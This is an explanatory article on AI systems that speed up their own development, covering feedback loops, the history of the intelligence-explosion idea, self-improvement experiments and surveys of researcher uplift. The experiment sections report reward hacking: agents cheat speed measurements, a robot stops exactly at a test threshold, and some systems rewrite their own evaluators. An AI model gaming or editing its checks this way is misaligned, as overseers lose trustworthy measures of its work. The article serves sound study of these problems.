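# AI that speeds up its own development: whether the pace rises over time, and what that does to research, the economy and society

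## How AI can speed up its own development

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 adds that in some projects AI systems also propose and test ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Handing over research work in this way is usually called AI R&D automation. It creates a feedback loop, because a more capable AI system can do more research, which can produce a more capable system.

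Some researchers expect AI progress to become faster and faster without further outside help, with large effects on the economy and society. Others expect it to level off. Both groups attended a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), new data may not settle the dispute, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

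### The loop and its inputs

The work in the loop is partly engineering and partly science. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. The ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing is called research taste. Toner and colleagues found that, at the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding.

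Much of this research aims to raise algorithmic efficiency, so that training a model to a given level of capability takes less computing power, or "compute". If a new training method reaches the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

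In the simplest models, efficiency multiplies the compute that a company uses for training, so doubling either one improves the finished system by the same amount. Forecasters call the product of the two "effective compute". More effective compute gives a more capable model, which researchers use, often before its public release, to improve efficiency further. Cunningham and colleagues call this cycle the core feedback loop.

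Progress in AI affects later progress in two other ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and a better model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data.

Besides the AI systems themselves, the loop draws on staff, data and compute. Data includes the text that a model learns from and the practice environments in which it learns by trial and error. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone. Compute has three uses:

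- Training compute goes into the final training run of a model.
- Experiment compute goes into trying out research ideas, including training runs whose results never reach a product.
- Inference compute runs finished models, among them the AI agents that do research.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%.

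Most of these inputs have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. More people and more chips would produce rapid progress even without help from AI, so rapid progress is weak evidence that AI is driving it.

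An input becomes a bottleneck when it limits overall progress even though everything else is plentiful. For example, a thousand AI agents that can generate many ideas achieve little if each idea needs a long experiment and the company only has enough chips to run ten experiments at a time.

Economists express the strength of each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If one percent more AI capability yields 0.3 percent more research, the elasticity is 0.3. If it stays at 0.3, a tenfold rise in capability about doubles the amount of research, since 10 to the power of 0.3 is roughly 2. Elasticities multiply along a chain of links, so a low elasticity at one link reduces the effect of the whole loop. If one percent more research in turn raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.5 percent,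 then one percent more capability raises that rate by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 percent. Elasticities can also change over time, and they fall when a bottleneck starts to limit output.

### Two measures of capability

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to devise scales for it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of twelve hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person twelve hours, though the AI may finish much sooner.

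*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least" 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. It can compare old and new models even when the tests that challenged the old model are too easy for the new one. The scores are meaningful relative to one another. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

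Cunningham and colleagues treat the ECI as a logarithmic scale, where equal steps in score correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, they find that the score rises about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that rate, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15.

### Loop, automation, acceleration, explosion

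Discussions of AI that builds AI often fail to distinguish between a feedback loop, the full automation of research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the ones listed after it.

A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes an input to it. Most technologies arguably fit this definition. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. Some of the experts whom Toner and colleagues brought together saw AI research tools similarly, as successors to modern programming languages and digital spreadsheets.

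Full automation means that AI systems do all the research without human intervention. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from *automatability*, the point at which AI could match human researchers at equal cost, because companies may keep employing people for some time afterward. Neither determines whether research speeds up. A fully automated laboratory would slow down if each discovery took much more work than the one before. Research could also speed up while people still take part. Anthropic describes one such future, in which efficiency gains compound while humans continue to choose research directions and judge results.

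The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used in several senses. AISI and Anthropic both reserve it for full automation, while other writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. A middle sense is that AI improves AI, and each improved version helps make the next improvement. This sense doesn't specify how much people still do or whether progress speeds up.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing power. More exactly, the technology's growth *rate* rises with its level while those inputs stay fixed. Three imaginary histories show how continuing acceleration differs from a constant pace or a single speedup. All begin at one point a month on a scale like the ECI. In the first, the pace never changes. In the second, it rises to two points a month at the start of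 the second year and stays there. In the third, it doubles at the start of every year.

| Total points gained by the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace, 1 point a month | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Single step up to 2 points a month | 12 | 36 | 60 | 84 |
| Pace that doubles every year | 12 | 36 | 84 | 180 |

The steady pace is already fast. Because the scale is logarithmic, a constant yearly gain in points means exponential growth in effective compute. With the slope above, 12 points a year is about sixfold growth every year. A single step up could come from a new tool that doubles what researchers get done and then improves no further. It could also come from an improvement with a natural limit. For example, code that uses half of what a chip can deliver can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

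Only the pace that doubles every year keeps accelerating. Its row in the table matches the single step's until the end of year 2, so an observer with perfect measurements could not tell them apart at that date. Even several doublings in a row would not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a company could produce the same figures by adding chips and staff fast enough. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without those additions.

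An intelligence explosion usually means a very fast and very large rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. If the pace of progress doubles every year, capability is still finite on every date, so the strict version requires the doublings to come faster and faster. For example, if capability first rises by 1 point a month, and that pace doubles after 12 months, again after 6 more, again after 3 more and so on, then each stage adds 12 points and infinitely many stages fit into 24 months.

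### Origins of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage, including Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and declined to guess how its successors would be designed.

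Twenty years later the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put the loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that society spends money at a constant rate *R* on machines that can do computer science. Let *c* be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then

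dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = k·c.

The left-hand equation means that the community grows by whatever computing power the money buys. By the right-hand one, computing power becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant *k* so that a community of the original size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

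dc/dt = R + k(c² − 1)/2.

The squared term causes the explosion. Once *c* is large, doubling the community makes it grow four times as fast, so *c* reaches infinity on a definite date.

Solomonoff estimated the date by guessing that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives *R* = 0.1, and the infinity arrives after about 11 years. With a tenth of the spending, it arrives after about 21 years.

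Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, because such results usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. The assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 within the 11 years. To convey the social effects, he listed a century of inventions, from automobiles and aeroplanes to fission power and large digital computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. Unlike his feedback loop, which depended on the price of hardware, the core loop in today's models depends on better algorithms.

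The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and plausibly with coining it, in writings of 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. Yudkowsky also debated the prospect with the economist Robin Hanson, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

### The argument in premises

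Good moved from a machine that can design machines to an explosion in one sentence. Current versions of the argument need more steps:

1. AI adds substantially to research work. The quantity at issue is uplift, meaning how much more a researcher or team gets done with AI than without it.
2. The added work yields enough improvement to outrun rising difficulty. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries early, so each new generation of AI must bring enough extra research to more than make up for harder problems.
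3. No other input holds the loop back. Compute, data, the time that experiments take and the remaining human work must not become bottlenecks.
4. So the pace of AI progress rises by itself.
5. Faster AI progress changes the economy and society.

Statement 4 follows only if the first three are all true at the same time, and the acceleration lasts only as long as they remain true. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but the supply of chips limited the speed of research, progress would speed up only a little.

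Statement 5 is a separate claim because the capability that drives the loop may differ from the capability the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, skill at improving algorithms and at other tasks with easily checked results, from broad capability, skill at work across the economy. The loop needs only narrow capability. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at writing training code and proving theorems, while its ability to run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract improved no faster than before.

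## Do systems that train or rewrite themselves improve faster as they go?

An AI company's staff and chip supply grow while its models improve, so it is hard to tell how much the models speed up their own development. Researchers can follow some smaller feedback loops from start to finish. In these, a program generates its own training data or rewrites its own code over days or weeks, on a known budget, and researchers compare each version with the one before.

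### A test for recursive gain

A system improves itself if version 2 does its tasks better than version 1. It improves *recursively* only if version 2 is also better than version 1 at producing a successor, given the same resources. An agent might meet only the first condition by learning to fix more software bugs without getting any better at designing agents.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe an experiment for the second condition, which they call a swap test. Their word for the part of a system that proposes changes is the "improver". Researchers make two identical copies of a starting system. The earlier improver works on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same budget. The researchers then score both results on tasks that played no part in development. If g(*s*, *I*) is the expected gain when improver *I* works on system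 *s*, the later improver passes when

g(*s*, *I*_later) > g(*s*, *I*_earlier),

with the same system *s* on both sides.

A rising score curve can't replace this test, because the system and its improver change together in an ordinary run. Chen and colleagues give the example of two systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the earlier improver works on the first system and the later one on the second, progress seems to speed up eightfold, although the improvers are equally good. The opposite mistake is also possible, because gains may shrink as a system nears the top score, even while its improver gets better.

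Running the swap test once shows only that one improver beats another. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat it over several versions, count all the resources used, and find that the advantage keeps growing.

### Self-play in Go and in language models

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained itself to play Go, a game with exact rules. It started from random play and used no human games, as David Silver and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually chose a better move than the network alone would have. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner. The improved network strengthened the search, which produced the next training data.

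AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed during its 40-day training run. After three days, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. By day 21 it matched AlphaGo Master, a later version rated about 1,100 Elo points higher. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. The remaining 19 days added about 330 points, so the pace fell from roughly 60 points a day to under 20. The search procedure and learning rule, both designed by DeepMind, did not change during training.

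*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It starts with two copies of one model and no training problems. One copy, the Challenger, earns rewards for setting problems at the edge of what the other copy, the Solver, can do, and the Solver earns rewards for solving them. The procedure raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gained 3.81 points on general reasoning over three rounds, according to the project page.

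R-Zero's problems come without answers, unlike a game of Go, which has a definite winner. Systems of this kind rely on signals from the models themselves, such as agreement among several answers to the same question. If most of the answers share a mistake, the system treats the mistake as the correct answer, and this is more likely with harder problems.

According to *R-Diverse* (2026), such training often becomes unsustainable and may collapse after early gains, partly because the problems only look varied. Each batch contains different wording, but the same reasoning skills recur, and types of problem from earlier rounds come back. Another reason, according to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), is that over long runs the problem-setter learns reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what its designers wanted. In this case, it sets artificially complicated problems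 that teach the solver nothing.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter that decides which generated problems enter training caused an irreversible collapse, whatever the reward design. Even with good filtering, a model can run out of new things to learn from its data. Further training then behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy its own outputs, according to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026).

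Better guidance can keep a loop going for longer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* adds a third role, in which the language model scores each new problem for relevance and elegance. The experiment used theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solved more problems than a model with 671 billion parameters that had four attempts at each. This is strong evidence of self-improvement, but showing recursive gain would require comparing how well the early and late models teach the same student.

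### Programs that rewrite programs

Other systems leave the model unchanged and rewrite its harness, the code that controls an agent's prompts, tools, memory and search. A prominent example is Jenny Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it uses tests instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of coding agents and selects one to modify its own code. The modified version then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it works well enough. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

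A harness is code, so an agent that programs better might also be better at editing its own. But Chen and colleagues point out that a coding agent's own score can diverge from the performance of its descendants. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which a fixed agent did all the editing, and that version did worse. This result supports letting the editor change over a whole run, but it doesn't compare fixed and changing editors on the same agents, because the runs were editing different ones after the first few steps.

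AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One program that AlphaEvolve improved divides large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. The new version made these operations 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operations took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

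Future versions of AlphaEvolve can run on the Gemini models that benefit from its work, which creates a feedback loop. But a 1% saving is small, equivalent to about 0.07 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and estimated that these gains take months to reach its next version.

### An eight-day unattended run

The company Weco AI aimed at recursive gain more directly with AIDE², an AI research agent that works on its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task, such as training a model to a target, and a fixed sum of money to spend. It tries out solutions and submits one, and the system grades it on hidden data. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their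 grades, then proposes a rewrite. The system keeps the rewrite only if the average grade rises.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. The system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which human engineers developed over two years, scored 0.749. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not become more frequent.

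Some of the seven accepted rewrites may have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that if every proposal were useless but the scores were noisy, a loop that keeps each new highest score would still accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average. Seven is more than that, but two further runs of AIDE² accepted only two and four. The calculation assumes that errors in the scores are independent, which may not be true in real runs. Even so, the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself.

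Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on all four. One benchmark involved a weather-forecasting model, a type of problem absent from the selection tasks. However, the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so later versions were not always better.

The rewrites were sensible engineering. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one divided its effort among five strategies and regularly continued the best solution under a different strategy. The final agent also used a short summary of its history where the original had put the full history into most prompts. This made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for further attempts.

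Selecting agents by their scores could have favored ones that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues checked this on a separate set of tasks, where agents write fast code for graphics chips and can raise their measured speed without making real training faster. The rate of this cheating, known as reward hacking, fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the commercial agent. With a sample of only 38 cases, the gap between the last agent and the commercial one is about three cases.

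The commercial agent did all of the rewriting during the eight days, so the run could not show whether the improved agents were better at improving agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test that they call the ignition test. They started from the step-47 agent and had it and the commercial agent each try to improve it, in three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 when the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the commercial agent did. The step-47 agent's runs got close to their final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. A decisive answer would need more runs than they could afford.

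### Results that pass the test

Few researchers have run a swap test. Chen and colleagues examined papers up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of 26 studies that describe their own system as recursive and claim to have produced a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four report a swap test with equal budgets. The later improver won in three of those four.

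In the fourth, from Eric Zelikman and colleagues, a self-improved program for improving other programs helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. One of the three positive results, from a system called MASS, also needs caution because language models judged most of the gains, and scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer pass. Its system improves a model by generating training data, editing the harness and retraining the model, and a scheduler chooses the order. After each round, another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The same open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is used in every role, so no stronger model acts as a teacher.

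For the swap test, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the system produced by round 1. With the same budget, the original improver raised one copy's average score across four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the rewritten improver raised the other's by 7.2. The researchers then continued both paths to a fifth round.

| Average points gained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 together | Round 5 | Total |
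|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original improver throughout | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Improver rewritten after each round | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 26.2 |

Only round 2 is a strict test of swapping one improver for the other, because after that the two branches work on different systems. The equal budgets also leave out the resources used to rewrite the improver, which a full account would include. Even taken at face value, the result is far from acceleration. The rewritten improver was better and delayed the slowdown, but its gains still shrank from round to round.

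*RSI-Env* (November 2026) reported steady gains over two steps. An agent first edited its harness, which raised its score on a test of factual questions from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples, and the model trained on them reached 88%. This counts as recursive gain only if the updated agent was better than the original at writing those examples. Other experiments in the paper give reason to doubt that it was, since stronger outside models were not consistently better at making improvements.

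Surveys of the field from 2026 reach compatible conclusions. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but in their view existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The main point of *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) is that producing a stronger agent does not necessarily produce a stronger way of improving agents. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a loop as recursive if a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. This is a looser standard than the swap test, because the change may not make the system any better at producing improvements.

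### What stops the loops

Systems have less room to improve on a fixed task as their scores rise. Tan and colleagues also let six leading models edit their own harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The average gain was 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third, by which time the average score was 91.3%. The models with the lowest starting scores sustained their gains best.

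Not every slowdown happens because scores are near the maximum. In the five-round experiment, the average score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 40 to only about 66 out of 100. Tan and colleagues argue that their procedures mainly rearrange ability the model already has. Knowledge it lacks must come from outside the loop, for example from a document, an experiment or a human expert.

When agents have learned everything a fixed test can teach them, one response is to let the test change too. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that does this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. An agent and its evaluator could come to share errors. Chen and colleagues report that the system's proof-writing agent scored 4.03 when its own evaluator was left off the judging panel, about the same as a human-engineered agent at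 4.08.

Weak scoring can also make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. In a self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou, which Chen and colleagues cite, the share of answers approved by a model's own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so using a second model as a judge was a poor safeguard.

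The problem also occurs in physical tasks. Jiaming Wang ran a robotics loop for 123 rounds. The loop accepted a change only if it passed several tests, one of which measured whether the robot had come within a set distance of its target. The agent learned to stop exactly at that distance, and the robot never completed the intended task. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted.

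Checking a rewrite carefully is expensive, because a full evaluation may involve dozens of long research tasks. With a cheaper, noisier evaluation, the system may accept a harmful change, and every later change then builds on it. Repeating the whole loop costs even more. Chen and colleagues found that 73% of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursive either ran the loop once or did not state how many times they ran it.

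Finally, each loop has parts it can't change. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its rules for keeping an archive and choosing parents. AIDE² can't retrain its models or alter its acceptance rule, and in Tan and colleagues' system nothing revises the outermost agent. Some of these limits are deliberate, because a system that can edit its own test can raise its score by making the test easier. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system did change its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard for checking the changes.

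## How much AI speeds up AI researchers

In the experiments above, AI systems did most of the work alone. At AI companies people still direct the research, so the strength of the loop depends on how much more they get done with AI than without it. Estimates since 2025 range from a slowdown to a 13-fold saving of time. Much of the spread arises because the studies measure different things:

- The share of code written by AI is easy to count but shows little about speed, because AI may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.
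- Uplift on a task compares how long the task takes with and without AI.
- Uplift of a whole researcher covers everything that person does, including reading, planning and meetings.
- The speed-up of research output is the change in how fast AI systems improve, which also depends on compute.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the uplift a company's researchers get from AI as how many times faster they would have to work, without any AI assistance, for the company to get as much done as it does now. The speedup applies to everything they do, including thinking and meetings.

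### From a faster task to faster research

Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 + 60/10 = 46 hours, so the researcher is only about 2.2 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the researcher would still need 40 hours, which limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports an example among its own engineers, who now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

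Research output speeds up by less than the researcher does. Redwood Research guesses that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(researcher speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, researchers who work 2.2 times as fast improve algorithms about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect, so AI progress as a whole goes about 1.4 times as fast. Redwood Research considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for researcher speed, which would make overall progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

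The 2.2 figure also holds only if the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. This can raise their uplift above 2.2 if the extra work is valuable, but it also inflates any measure that counts the extra work as the time it would have taken without AI.

### METR's randomised trials

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure how AI affects developers' speed on real tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

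The slowdown finding is out of date, since the trial used AI from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because most later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

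METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

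METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up developers materially, although the measured times alone are weak support for this. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is further evidence, but they had earlier doubted that AI could slow them down.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an easier method that needs no control group. It analyzed 5,305 records of work that seven technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. METR treats such figures as upper bounds on the productivity gain because they leave out all work done without the agent and include tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

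### What workers report

Surveys can cover a person's whole job, including work that is hard to time. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. They estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was a threefold speedup.

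Three other questions were about value. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

People's use of AI for extra tasks of little importance could explain the gap between speed and value. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive data dashboard. It would have taken far longer without AI, but the project hardly needed it. Value is therefore a better guide to research progress, although respondents find it harder to judge.

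When asked the same value question about each date, the median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR has several reasons to think these estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

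Anthropic has reported higher figures for its own staff. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which they were already using internally. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as without any AI. The estimate covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. In the model's system card, the testing report published with its release, Anthropic said it took the fourfold figure seriously and found it consistent with the company's own experience. In a later essay, it said the true uplift was probably "somewhat lower".

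Redwood Research doubts that the productivity uplift was anywhere near fourfold. It guesses, with low confidence, that the figure for researchers at Anthropic is about 1.55. It also notes that the system card left the meaning of "productivity uplift" unclear. An employee who reports a fourfold uplift may mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim than that AI helps as much as having everyone work four times as fast.

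Anthropic's earlier staff surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were much smaller, with fewer than 20 people each. In February 2026 the company used one such survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions, as its own trial had shown, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

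The poll of 130 people solved the problem of small samples, but a larger sample does not correct a bias that most respondents share. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' work instead.

Staff who report large gains may still consider the model a poor substitute for a colleague. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

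### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

Measuring code output avoids relying on self-reports. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures imply that up to 20% of the new total, or 1.6 times the old total, came from other sources. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, so the 80% figure is probably an undercount. Anthropic also says it is an undercount, because its tracking has gaps and the remainder includes automatically generated code.

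Neither figure measures uplift. Redwood Research has argued that productivity might not even double when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. For example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have spent four years on those fixes without AI, so it did not gain four years of its usual research.

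Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure for code output still implies an uplift above 2. Kwa is a METR researcher, and his colleagues partly disagree with him. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI speeds up only coding. In the simplest economic model, Cobb-Douglas, the value of research is then the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code therefore multiplies the value of research by √8, or about 2.8.

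This model makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two must come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. If *g* is the speed-up of an hour of coding and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on it, their uplift is

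U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

The uplift from a known speed-up depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0 the formula is Amdahl's law, which gives 2.2 in the earlier example. As σ approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas, which gives 10^0.6, or about 4.

Kwa's observation is that the uplift from a known rise in code *output* hardly depends on σ at all. Researchers who produce eight times the code may be coding at enormous speed for a small part of the day, or at a moderate speed for most of it:

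| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

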